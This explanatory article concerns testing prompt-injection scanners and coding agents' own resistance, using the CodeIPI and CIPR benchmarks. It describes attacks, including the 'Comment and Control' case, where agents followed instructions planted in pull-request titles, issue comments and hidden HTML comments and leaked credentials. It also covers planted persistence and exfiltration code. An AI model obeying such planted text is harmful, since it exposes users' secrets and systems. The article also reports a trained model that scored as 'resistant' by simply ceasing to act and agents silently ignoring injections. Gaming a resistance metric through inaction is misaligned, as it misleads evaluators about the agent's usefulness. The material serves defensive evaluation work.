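# Testing prompt-injection scanners for AI agents when the model itself resists attacks

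## What scanners and models each do against planted instructions

An AI agent is software in which a large language model uses tools to carry out a task. The user writes a request, the model picks a tool to open a file, run a command or fetch a web page, and the software around the model runs it. The output goes back to the model, which picks the next step. Coding agents such as Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex can read files, run shell commands, browse the web and change a codebase with little human oversight (Maloyan and Namiot, *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, 2026).

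Much of what such an agent reads comes from strangers, since anyone can file a bug report on a public project or publish a web page. *Indirect prompt injection* means placing instructions in such material so that an agent that reads it does what the attacker wants. The attack can fail because a *scanner* flags the planted text, or because the model reads the instruction and does not follow it. A scanner is a component separate from the agent's own reasoning, and many papers call it a "detector" or "guardrail". A model's *inherent resistance* is the share of injections it does not follow when no scanner is present.

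### Why planted instructions work at all

A model receives text from sources with very different levels of trust, such as a user's request and a comment in a file, as a single sequence of tokens (word fragments), and the same layers process all of it, as Gupta and Tembey explain in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026). Markers in the sequence show where the user's turn or a tool's output begins. But the markers are also tokens, and nothing in the architecture forces the model to treat a tool's output only as data.

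In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker gets a database to execute stored data as a command. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by guaranteeing that the database engine never interprets the input as an instruction. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far, so there is no equivalent separation between data and instructions to enforce. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever find a complete fix for prompt injection.

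In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, published an attack called "Comment and Control" on coding agents that run on GitHub, where many developers keep their code, propose changes to it ("pull requests") and report bugs ("issues"). SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* lists three vulnerable agents. Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review followed instructions in the title of a pull request, Google's Gemini CLI Action followed instructions in comments on an issue, and GitHub's own Copilot Agent followed instructions in an HTML comment hidden from people viewing the page. Each agent then leaked credentials, such as API keys and access tokens, through GitHub itself. The first two attacks required no action from the victim's employees, because the workflows start automatically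 when someone opens a pull request or an issue, according to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*. Copilot needed a person to assign it the issue.

GitHub had protected Copilot with an environment-variable filter, a secret scanner and a network firewall. All three failed, but they were there to protect secrets and restrict outbound traffic, and none of them checked incoming text for instructions. Anthropic rated the flaw critical and removed one tool from its agent, while Google added guardrail wording to the system prompt. All three companies paid bounties, but The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* found that none had published an advisory, so people on older versions may not know they are exposed. Similar agents are common. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2026 GitHub search that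 returned roughly 30,300 workflow files referring to Anthropic's Claude Code Action alone.

An attack that succeeds is easy to read: whatever defences were there, none held. The trouble starts with attacks that fail.

### Kinds of scanner

The simplest scanners are pattern rules, which search for known phrases or text that matches a regular expression. They are fast and take little compute, but they are weak because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases.

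The usual scanner is a small classifier, a language model fine-tuned on examples of injected and harmless text to return a score between 0 and 1. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compares fifteen of these, including Meta's Prompt Guard 2, that range from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They are attractive because a team can add one without changing the agent or its model.

A third approach uses a general-purpose language model as a judge. Liu gives the model the user's request and one tool output, and asks whether the output contains an attempt to steer the assistant into actions or tasks that the user never requested. The score is the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as the first token of the answer. The judge sees the user's request as well as the suspicious text, which is all that most small classifiers see. This ought to help, because "forward this file to the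 accountant" may be an attack in one conversation and a normal instruction in another.

The last kind reads the internal state of the agent's own model while it processes the text. Gupta and Tembey compare five methods:

- PIShield takes the model's activations (the numbers that a layer computes) at the final token of the prompt, and a linear classifier sorts them into clean and injected.
- Attention Tracker watches certain attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on, and raises its score as they turn away from the user's instruction.
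- Role probes measure whether text from an untrusted source has an internal representation like that of a system or user message.
- Exposure probes predict whether the agent has just met an injection in a tool result, whatever it does next.
- The Jacobian lens translates activations into words that the model may be about to use.

All five need access to the model's internals, which operators of open-weight models have but customers of commercial APIs normally don't.

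### Where a scanner sits and what a flag does

A scanner can check text before the model reads it, or check an action before the agent performs it. Liu's paper studies the first approach, in which the scanner examines every tool output before it enters the model's context. If the scanner flags an output, the system either drops it or stops the task and asks a person. Either response disrupts the task when the flag is wrong. For example, an agent cannot finish changing a password if it never receives confirmation that the change went through.

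In OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu write that the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering, and that filters between the agent and the outside world do not usually catch them. A plausible business email with a dishonest request contains no suspicious string, and recognising it is about as hard as recognising a lie, often without the context that would expose it. ChatGPT therefore has a check called Safe Url for when information from the conversation is about to go to a third party. It either shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way. Because Safe Url looks for dangerous transfers rather than injections, it can work even when nobody noticed the planted text.

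A milder response to a flag is to pass the text on with a warning attached. The input probe in Claude Code does this, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In a test, the model's resistance plays no part in the outcome if the scanner drops the text. If the scanner only adds a warning, the model still has to read and resist the attack, so both contribute when the attack fails.

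### Where inherent resistance comes from

Training is the most obvious source of a model's resistance to planted instructions. OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by origin, with system messages first, then the developer, then the user, then tool outputs. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes one training set for this. Each exercise contains a simple instruction from a higher-ranking source and a message from a lower-ranking source written to make the model break it. A short script checks whether the answer obeys the higher-ranking instruction, and reinforcement learning rewards the model when it does. After this training, a version of GPT-5 Mini rose from 0.76 to 0.91 on TensorTrust, a test of conflicts between developer and user, and its resistance to instructions in tool outputs improved on both injection benchmarks OpenAI tried. However,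 its win rate against the older o1 in ordinary chat fell from 0.71 to 0.66.

The system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model, can matter as much. In *BASIS*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran 500 attacks on the open model Qwen3-8B while it classified the sentiment of texts, under six wordings of the system prompt. With no scanner in place, 322 attacks failed under the first wording, 235 under the second, and all 500 under the two strongest. The same model's resistance thus ranged from 47% to 100% depending on a few sentences in its prompt, although classifying sentiment is a much simpler job than an agent's.

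The *coding tool*, often called the harness, also affects whether an attack succeeds. It is the software around the model (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor) that supplies its prompts, tools and permissions. Many coding tools load a configuration file from the project and present it to the model as trusted guidance. Isbarov and colleagues gave Google's Gemini models the same malicious instruction by two routes. It failed in every run when it was in a pull request's description, and succeeded in every run when it was in a configuration file that arrived with the pull request. A model's learned distrust of pull requests therefore helps little when the coding tool presents the attacker's file as trusted. Two of the nine models in the study, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, resisted the instruction by both routes, so the choice of model still matters. Coding tools also include sandboxes and network rules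 that can stop an attack after the model has obeyed, and a careless test will attribute that protection to the model.

Resistance also depends on the attacker. A *static* attack is a fixed text that a tester replays unchanged, while an *adaptive* attack is one the attacker revises after seeing how the target responded. Against GPT-5.1, OpenAI's automated attacker GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. So a resistance figure applies only to the combination of model, prompt, coding tool and attacker that was tested.

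### The measures

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of attack attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal | 12 of 200 attempts succeed: 6% |
| Detection rate (true-positive rate, recall) | Share of injected texts that the scanner flags | 90 flags on 100 injected texts: 90% |
| False-alarm rate (false-positive rate) | Share of harmless texts that the scanner flags | 3 flags on 300 harmless texts: 1% |
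| Decision threshold | Score above which the scanner flags a text | A text scoring 0.6 draws a flag at a threshold of 0.5 and none at 0.7 |
| AUROC | Chance that a random injected text scores higher than a random harmless one | Injected texts score 0.9 and 0.4, harmless ones 0.6 and 0.1; the injected text wins 3 of 4 pairings: 0.75 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision, the share of flags that are correct | Precision 0.8 and detection rate 0.5: F1 is 0.62 |
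| Utility | Share of the user's legitimate tasks that the agent completes | 85 of 100 tasks done: 85% |

Measuring attack success requires deciding what counts as success. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, pairs a user's task with an attacker's task, then inspects the state of the simulated environment and the record of tool calls, as *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) describes. Another method is to plant a *canary*, a unique string or command whose appearance in the agent's actions shows that it followed the injection. Relying on looser judgements can change the measured success rate. In *INFUSE* (2026), a language model evaluator judged that 19.6% of undefended attack runs had compromised the agent, compared with 15.4% under a rule-based check.

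Lowering a scanner's threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work. The default threshold for Liu's scanners is 0.5, but Liu prefers to compare them at whatever threshold gives each a false-alarm rate of 1%, because an agent reads far more harmless text than injected text. If an agent reads 10,000 harmless outputs and 10 injected ones, a scanner with 90% detection and 1% false alarms produces 9 correct flags and 100 wrong ones. False alarms also accumulate within a task. If the agent reads 40 harmless outputs and false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. To find out whether a scanner reacts to the injection or just to the surrounding text, a tester needs a *clean control*, which is the same task and text with the injection removed.

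AUROC does not depend on a threshold (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking), so it does not show how a scanner behaves at the threshold a team will actually use. F1 can make a useless scanner look better than it is. In a test set where half the texts are injected, a scanner that flags everything has a precision of 0.5, a detection rate of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. Known-answer detection inserts a secret key and checks whether the model still repeats it after reading the text, so in effect it measures the model's lack of resistance. In tests by Qin and colleagues, it got the same F1 of 0.667 on Qwen3-8B, with an AUROC of 0.5, because the model resisted the injections and kept the key, which made attacked and clean inputs look alike. On Gemma2-2B, a model that attackers hijack easily, the method's average AUROC was 0.98.

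Gupta and Tembey calculated scanners' AUROC separately for attacks that succeeded and attacks that failed. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Attention Tracker scored 0.949 on successful attacks and 0.691 on failed ones, while PIShield scored 0.637 on successful attacks and 0.898 on failed ones. Which scanner scores higher on a benchmark therefore depends partly on how many of the benchmark's attacks the model resists on its own.

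### Four outcomes of an attack

Whether a text contains an injection is a separate question from whether the model obeys it. A scanner can flag or miss an attack, and the model can obey or resist it, so each attack has four possible outcomes. The columns below describe what the model does, or would do, if the scanner does not intervene.

| | Model follows the instruction | Model does not follow it |
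|---|---|---|
| **Scanner flags the text** | The scanner stops an attack that would have succeeded | The attack would have failed anyway; blocking may cost the user the task |
| **Scanner does not flag it** | The attack succeeds | The model's resistance alone stops the attack |

An attack visibly succeeds in only one of the four cells, where the scanner misses it and the model follows it. The other three all look like a working defence. In the experiment by Qin and colleagues, PromptGuard, a text classifier, flagged all 500 attacks under every wording of the developer's instructions, so none got through. Without it, 178 attacks would have succeeded under the first wording, but none under the strongest wordings, because the model already resisted them all. Counting only failed attacks would have given the same perfect result in both cases. PromptGuard's F1 on this task was only 0.684, barely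 above what a scanner gets by flagging everything, which suggests that it also rejected most of the clean texts.

When a scanner blocks a text, the model never reads it, so testers can't tell whether the model would have resisted the attack on its own. One way to find out is to repeat the attacks with the scanner switched off. Anthropic did something similar for its Chrome extension, charting attack success for the model alone, with its old safeguards, and with improved ones. Testers can also do a *log-only run*, in which the scanner records its verdict but doesn't block or warn. They can then compare the verdict with the model's behaviour for each attack and calculate what the scanner would have added.

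Neither remedy helps much when there is a *floor effect*, meaning that attacks succeed so rarely without a scanner that no scanner can show an improvement. VentureBeat reported an example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In a constrained coding environment with no safeguards, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the same model operated a graphical interface, the chance of a breach within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

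## CodeIPI, a test of models with instructions planted in code and issues

A tester needs to know how often the model ignores attacks on its own to work out what a scanner adds. *CodeIPI* measures this for coding agents, with no scanner present. It is part of Inspect Evals, the UK AI Security Institute's open collection of tests for language models, and "IPI" stands for indirect prompt injection. The test gives an agent 45 small bug-fixing tasks, 35 with an instruction planted in the project and 10 without.

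Of the 35 planted instructions, ten are in the text of the issue the agent has to fix, ten in comments in the source code, ten in the README (a project's introductory documentation) and five in configuration files. Fifteen are meant to make the agent leak secret data, ten to make it run a command, and ten to achieve persistence (a change to the project or the machine that still has an effect after the agent has finished). Twenty include a claim to some kind of authority, and the rest are plain requests.

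The agent is a basic loop with two tools, a command line and Python. It runs inside a Docker container, an isolated environment with its own files. The container has no network connection, so an agent that obeys an attacker does no harm.

### How CodeIPI scores a run

Three of the four scoring methods look for traces of an action, so they don't require anyone to interpret the agent's intent. To detect leaks, the container holds canaries in environment variables (named values that programs can read) and in a file outside the project. The agent doesn't need them to fix the bug. The scorer counts a leak if a canary's value appears in a tool's output or in the agent's own text. This works without a network connection because the value appears in the record even if it couldn't have been sent anywhere.

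When a planted instruction tells the agent to run a command, it includes a marker unique to that task, and the scorer searches the agent's tool calls for that marker. An agent runs many commands during a normal repair, so without the marker it would be hard to tell which ones came from the attacker.

Persistence needs a different method because the evidence is a changed file. Before the agent starts, the scorer computes a SHA-256 hash of every file in the workspace, a short value that changes if even one character of the file changes. After the run, it compares the hashes and looks for new or altered files that can affect later work, such as the list of packages to install or the scripts that git runs automatically. It can therefore detect such a change even if the agent leaves it out of its final message.

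The last method uses a language model to read the run and decide whether the agent explicitly pointed out the injection. This is the least objective of the four measurements. *INFUSE* used human reviewers to check models' judgements on a related question, whether a run had been compromised. A committee of three models agreed closely with the human consensus (a kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but a single model scored only 0.53 and tended to miss compromises.

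Traces can also produce false positives. If an agent deletes a malicious comment with a command that quotes it, the marker appears in the agent's tool calls and the scorer counts the agent as having obeyed. A correct repair that requires a change to the package list could be misjudged in the same way. Running the same scorer on tasks without injections catches some of these errors. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) did this with four models, and no marker or canary appeared in any clean trial. This check would still miss the deleted-comment error, because a clean task has no malicious comment to delete, so somebody also has to read a sample of the runs.

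CodeIPI counts a run as correct only if the agent resisted the injection and fixed the bug. It also reports resistance and task completion separately, which is its most useful feature.

### The results of April 2026

The published tables date from April 9, 2026, and no newer run has replaced them. They cover five models, all old by the end of 2026.

| Model | Injections resisted (of 35) | Tasks completed (of 45) | Correct runs (of 45) | Injections flagged |
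|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24 (68.6%) | 45 (100%) | 34 (75.6%) | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 (88.6%) | 45 (100%) | 41 (91.1%) | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 30 (85.7%) | 33 (73.3%) | 28 (62.2%) | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 (85.7%) | 20 (44.4%) | 18 (40.0%) | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34 (97.1%) | 41 (91.1%) | 40 (88.9%) | 0 |

GPT-4.1 resisted the most injections, but it continued the repair without flagging any of them. Across all five models, there was one explicit warning in 175 attacked runs, from Sonnet 4.6. *INFUSE* found a similar pattern in a far larger test of 19 models, none of which explicitly refused in more than 1.0% of attacked runs. Failing to report an injection doesn't harm the current task, but the planted text stays in the project, where the next agent to read it may be less resistant. A scanner can alert somebody to the attack even when the model would have resisted it.

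Inspect Evals also breaks down resistance by location for four of the models:

| Location | Attacks | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code comments | 10 | 40% | 90% | 80% | 100% |
| Issue text | 10 | 50% | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| README | 10 | 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Configuration files | 5 | 100% | 80% | 80% | 100% |

The two tables give different totals for Sonnet 4.6. Its results by location add up to 30 resisted attacks out of 35 (85.7%), while its overall figure is 31 out of 35. The difference is one attack in issue text that the model flagged. The breakdown by location counts it separately as "detected", while the overall rate counts it as resisted, which is more sensible because the agent did not comply. With that attack included, Sonnet 4.6 resisted 90% of the attacks in issue text. The discrepancy is small here, but for a model that flags attacks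 often, the same inconsistency could make a cautious agent look vulnerable.

Inspect Evals concludes that comments and issue text remain the most effective places for an attack, because the agent has to read them carefully to do its job. Sonnet 4's results fit this well, since it followed 11 of the 20 instructions in comments and issues and none of the 15 elsewhere. There is much less evidence from Sonnet 4.6, which failed four times, once in each location, and GPT-4.1, which failed only once.

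Even Sonnet 4 may appear resistant only because it never read the planted instructions. An agent can often fix a bug without opening the README, and an instruction it never read counts as resisted. To tell whether the model actually resisted, a tester would have to check in the log whether the planted text reached it, and calculate resistance only over the runs where it did.

### The default prompt and the repaired leak scorer

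All of these results come from runs with CodeIPI's default anti-injection prompt, which adds a warning to the model's instructions. CodeIPI has a setting that removes this prompt to measure what its documentation calls "raw vulnerability", but the published tables don't include any runs without it.

Anti-injection instructions could make a large difference. *INFUSE* tested them on five models, using 20 attacks and up to ten tasks chosen because undefended attacks often worked on them. Average attack success fell from 58.2% to 14.3%. Because of how the tasks were chosen, the size of that drop does not carry over to other tests, but it is large enough that GPT-4.1's 97.1% resistance rate cannot safely be attributed to the model alone. The instructions also raised the share of tasks completed under attack by 42.4 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but lowered it by 16.9 points for Gemma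 3 12B.

A team that uses a published resistance figure as the baseline for a scanner will underestimate what the scanner could add if the figure was measured with a protective prompt and the team's own agent has none. The coding tool and the wording of the user's request also change the figure, as *Beyond the Payload* (2026) shows for Codex, OpenCode and Claude Code.

On April 14, five days after the published run, a new version of CodeIPI fixed the leak scorer so that it checks the results of tool calls for canaries. The older scorer did not check these results properly, so it could miss a secret that appeared only in a command's output, such as when an agent ran a command that printed a file. Fifteen of the 35 attacks try to cause a leak, so the error could affect up to 15 results for each model.

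The repaired scorer checks one more place for leaks, so rescoring the same logs could lower the resistance figures but not raise them. The size of any drop is unknown. The scorer may also flag some innocent cases, such as an agent that lists every environment variable while looking for the bug, which is another reason to run it on clean tasks and review what it flags.

### How much 35 attacks can show

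Even with a perfect scorer, 35 attacks leave a lot of room for luck. The usual textbook margin of error takes the observed share *p* and the number of attempts *n*, and gives a 95% interval of

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For GPT-4.1, which resisted 34 of 35 attacks, the formula gives a range of 91.6% to 102.7%, but no model can resist more than 100% of attacks. No model refused to work on the ten clean tasks, so the formula gives a refusal rate of 0% with no margin of error, even though ten tasks are too few to establish that the true rate is zero.

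Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested the formula on tens of thousands of simulated test sets whose true scores they knew. It understated the uncertainty when samples were small. Even with 100 questions, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which for 95% confidence uses z = 1.96 in

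(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The extra terms pull the centre of the interval towards 50% and keep its ends between 0 and 100%. They also keep the interval from shrinking to nothing when every attempt has the same outcome. As *n* grows they fade away and the two formulas agree. Applied to CodeIPI, the Wilson formula gives these intervals:

| Result | Count | 95% Wilson interval |
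|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, all attacks resisted | 34 of 35 | 85% to 99% |
| Sonnet 4.6, all attacks resisted | 31 of 35 | 74% to 95% |
| Sonnet 4, all attacks resisted | 24 of 35 | 52% to 81% |
| Sonnet 4.6, comment attacks resisted | 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| Sonnet 4, comment attacks resisted | 4 of 10 | 17% to 69% |
| Any of the models, refusals on clean tasks | 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |

The intervals for GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4.6 overlap a good deal, so the test does not establish which model resists better, but the overlap doesn't prove that they are equal either. The Bayesian method compares them more directly. If every possible resistance rate is treated as equally likely before the test, and the two models' runs as independent, the probability that GPT-4.1's true rate is higher than Sonnet 4.6's is about 90%. That is decent evidence, but not conclusive.

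The evidence for an improvement from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.6 is stronger. The same calculation gives a probability of about 98% that the newer model is more resistant, although the size of the gain could be far from the reported 20 points. For comments alone the probability is about 99%, but this overstates the evidence because comments were singled out after the results were known, as the most striking of four locations.

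When two models have faced the same 35 attacks, it is better to compare them attack by attack. Some attacks are hard for every model, and pairing the results removes that shared difficulty from the comparison. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a paired Bayesian analysis for this, which needs each model's result on each attack, not just the totals. They also warn about questions that come in related groups. Attacks with similar wording tend to succeed or fail together. If the 35 attacks include such groups, they carry less information than 35 independent attacks would, and the intervals above are too narrow.

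None of these intervals accounts for attacks left out of the test. Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, took injection attempts that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had refused and reworded each of them 25 times, for 3,274 runs in all. Small changes in wording turned some refusals into partial or full compliance. Heverin concludes that tests with a single prompt overstate safety. Starting only from refusals exaggerates the effect somewhat, since the results couldn't get any safer, but in a fixed set like CodeIPI's, a model's resistance to one phrasing of a request to leak a key is still weak evidence that it would resist another.

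Having only 35 attacks is a bigger problem with newer models. The Claude Opus 5 system card, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), reports results on a different, more general injection benchmark. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.5% against the older Opus 4.8. Within 15 attempts, the success rates were 2.0% and 5.5%, compared with 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If CodeIPI's attacks worked at those single-attempt rates, Opus 5 would have a 93% chance of resisting all 35 and Opus 4.8 an 84% chance. Most likely both would score 100%, and the test would show no difference between them. Comparing scanners used with such models requires even larger samples.

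### Resistance by doing nothing

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each resisted 30 of the 35 attacks in CodeIPI, but GPT-4o completed 33 of the 45 tasks and GPT-4o-mini completed 20. GPT-4o-mini fixed the bug in only 18 of the 40 runs in which no attack succeeded (30 resisted and 10 clean).

The model resisted 30 of 35 attacks (85.7%), but the totals combine clean and attacked tasks, so they don't show how many of those 30 runs also produced a finished repair. The number is between 8, if it fixed all ten clean bugs, and 18, if it fixed none of them. That means 23% to 51% of the attacked runs ended the way a user would want. Ranking by correct runs also changes the order at the top of the table. GPT-4.1 resisted three more attacks than Sonnet 4.6, but Sonnet 4.6 had one more correct run.

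Inspect Evals describes this as a difference in priorities, in which GPT models give up some task success to resist attacks and Claude models do the reverse, but a difference in ability could also explain the results. A model that gets stuck early in a repair may never reach the planted instruction, or may lack the skill to carry it out, and it would look just as resistant. CodeIPI's false-positive rate does not separate the two explanations, because it counts only refusals to work on clean tasks. Failed attempts don't count, so GPT-4o-mini scored a perfect 0%.

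An independent researcher ran into an extreme version of this in July 2026. The researcher had built a set of attacks that each combined a harmless task for the agent with a planted instruction to call a different tool. A program checked whether the agent's next step was the attacker's call and counted any other outcome as resistance. The aim was to use direct preference optimisation to train open models to resist. This method trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, so that it becomes more likely to produce the preferred kind.

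Training on ready-made example sentences raised the resistance of Llama 3.1 8B only from 22.2% to 25.6%. The researcher then built the training pairs from the model's own answers, preferring those that resisted the attack and rejecting those that made the call the attacker wanted, and resistance rose to 84.4%. The same method worked even better on Mistral Nemo, which gained 82 points.

A gain that large looked suspicious, so the researcher ran Mistral Nemo on 89 prompts without injections. The model had called a tool on 65 of them before training, but called one on only a single prompt afterward. It had learned to stop calling tools, which defeats every attack that depends on a tool call but also makes the agent useless. The resistance score could not reveal this because it counted doing nothing as a success, just like doing the user's task.

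Llama 3.1 8B passed the same check. With the injections removed from 89 prompts, it acted on all of them both before and after training. That rules out a general reluctance to act, but clean prompts can't show whether a model stops acting when it sees suspicious text. So the researcher also looked at what Llama did under attack. It resisted the injection in 76 of 90 attacked prompts, calling the tool that the user's task needed in 73 and refusing in words in 3. It followed the attacker in the other 14.

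Memorisation was another possible explanation, but the evidence is mostly against it. The tools in the test did not appear in the training data. On a further set with different tools and attack techniques, resistance rose 37.5 points to 52.1%, so the training carried over, though less strongly. A remaining gap is that the clean-prompt check showed that Llama acted, but not that it completed the tasks correctly.

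A model that lacks skill can have a low attack success rate, just as one that takes no action can. *RepoGuardBench*, a 2026 benchmark of locally run coding agents, compared four sizes of the model Qwen2.5-Coder. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, attempted the attacker's unsafe action in 0% of runs, compared with 22% at 3 billion parameters, 58% at 7 billion and 83% at 14 billion. The smallest model probably could not do much of anything. Attack success alone would rank it as the safest of the four, so the benchmark also measures successful repairs.

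A low attack success rate sometimes results from how the test was run. *INFUSE* recorded attack success of only 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the lowest of its 19 models, but warns against reading the figure as robustness because a spending limit cut off many of that model's runs. A run that ends before the agent meets the injection doesn't test its resistance. Sonnet 4.6 completed 62.5% of the clean tasks in that test, compared with 100% of the tasks in CodeIPI, a difference that would give readers reason to look for a cause.

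An agent can complete the user's task and still follow planted instructions. In INFUSE, GPT-5 finished the task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, yet 26.3% of the attacks succeeded, often because it treated the planted instruction as a step the job required. In CodeIPI, Sonnet 4 fixed every bug but also followed 11 planted instructions. A resistance figure therefore needs to be reported with the share of tasks the agent completes on clean controls and the share it completes under attack. A low score on the clean controls points to a weak or passive agent, or a faulty test. A drop between the two shows that attacks disrupt the user's task even when they fail. In INFUSE, only 8.4% of attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, but its completion rate fell from 75.0% on clean tasks to 52.6% under attack.

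INFUSE allows this comparison because it also runs its tasks without an attack. CodeIPI has only 10 clean tasks for 35 attacked ones, so most of its attacked tasks have no clean counterpart.

Completion can itself be too coarse a measure. *SecFid* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of not obeying an instruction. Suppose a model is asked to translate a set of product reviews, one of which says to ignore the others and call the product terrible. The model can translate that sentence like the rest or leave it out. Both count as secure, but only the first is a correct translation. The paper uses "fidelity" to mean the share of content that a model keeps. The distinction applies to coding too, since bug reports and documentation contain many legitimate instructions that an agent needs to take into account.

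A security score does not measure whether a model handles text containing an injection correctly or just drops it. SecAlign and Defensive Tokens both prevented about 98% to 99% of injections from taking control. Hermon and colleagues examined 574 cases in which an undefended Llama 3.1 8B had obeyed the injection. With SecAlign, the model handled the text correctly in 54% of these cases and dropped it in 37%, compared with 27% and 60% with Defensive Tokens. In 252 scenarios with tool-using agents, security ranged from 94% to 100% and fidelity from 32% to 73%.

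A model can stay secure without dropping the text. Hermon and colleagues trained the SecAlign model further on a ranking that put handling the text as data first, ignoring it second and obeying it last. On an editing task that the training had not covered, fidelity rose from 46.5% to 83.2%, and security stayed above 99%.

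## How the coding tool and the user's wording change measured resistance

CodeIPI changes the model and keeps the rest of the agent the same. A benchmark called CIPR ("Coding In Poisoned Repos") also varies the coding tool and the wording of the user's request. A team at Zhejiang University published it in August 2026 with *Beyond the Payload*.

CIPR uses 20 real open-source projects, with malicious code planted in a configuration file or a test file. The agent gets one of four jobs: set up the project, run its tests, fix a bug or add a feature. CIPR words each job in four ways and gives the agent either no extra guidance, ordinary skill files (reusable instructions for particular kinds of work), or skill files plus security rules. The malicious code is either in the file itself or in a separate script that the file calls. That makes 20 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 1,920 instances.

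The planted code reads a system file and sends its contents to the attacker. It can run without the model obeying any written instruction, so CIPR is not purely a test of prompt injection. If the code is in a test file and the user asks the agent to run the tests, the agent triggers the code by doing what the user asked. The user's protection then depends on the agent noticing the code before running it.

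### How CIPR words requests and scores runs

To find out how people talk to coding agents, the team collected screenshots from the social networks X and Xiaohongshu and extracted 1,296 prompts. They kept 635 after removing those that were very short, very long, duplicated or not in English. A language model scored each prompt from 1 to 10 on twelve features, such as ambiguity, typos and emotional tone, and a clustering algorithm sorted the prompts into fifteen styles.

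The team tried all fifteen styles on part of the benchmark and kept the three whose attack success differed most clearly from that of a plain request. One is chatty and vague, one is terse, and one is vague and full of typos. The team then told another language model to rewrite each plain request in these styles while keeping the task the same.

A mock web server inside the container stands in for the attacker's server. An attack succeeds if the mock server receives a request containing the secret. This is a stricter test than CodeIPI's, which counts a leak as soon as a canary appears in the agent's output.

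The *alert rate* is the share of runs in which the agent explicitly identifies the malicious content, warns the user about it or refuses to run it. GPT-4o judges this from the transcript. Accidentally avoiding the attack or giving general security advice doesn't count. An agent can raise an alert after the secret has leaked, so one run can count as both an alert and a successful attack.

Two people checked GPT-4o's judgements on 192 transcripts. They found 20 alerts and so did GPT-4o, but it missed three of theirs and counted three that they did not. The overall rate was therefore right, though a comparison that depends on a few alerts would be unreliable.

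### The same model in two coding tools

The main experiment used GPT-5.4 in Codex. The team also ran GPT-5.5 in Codex, GPT-5.4 in OpenCode (another popular coding agent) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. These are the attack success rates without skill files or security rules, with all four wordings combined:

| Coding tool and model | Set up project | Run tests | Fix bug | Add feature | All tasks | Alert rate, all tasks |
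|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 29.6% | 44.7% | 4.4% | 11.9% | 22.6% | 10.5% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 23.8% | 41.9% | 10.6% | 15.6% | 23.0% | 12.8% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 12.2% | 13.1% | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.7% | 6.0% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 7.6% | 12.2% | 4.6% | 1.9% | 6.6% | 8.5% |

GPT-5.4 was about three times as vulnerable in Codex as in OpenCode. Replacing it with GPT-5.5 in Codex made almost no difference overall. Claude Code was the least vulnerable, but it also ran a different model, so the table can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the model.

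Results from smaller subsets of the data are much less reliable. When the user plainly asked the agent to set up the project, attacks succeeded in 31.0% of runs (13 of 42) with GPT-5.4 in Codex, 17.1% (6 of 35) with GPT-5.4 in OpenCode and 5.6% (2 of 36) with Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. The 95% Wilson intervals for the two GPT-5.4 results are 19% to 46% and 8% to 33%, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

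Combining the four wordings gives 48 successes in 162 setup runs for Codex and 19 in 156 for OpenCode, a gap of about 17 points (95% interval roughly 9 to 26). Over all four tasks, the gap is 15 points (roughly 11 to 19). These intervals are somewhat too narrow because the runs reuse the same 20 projects, but chance is a poor explanation for a gap this size.

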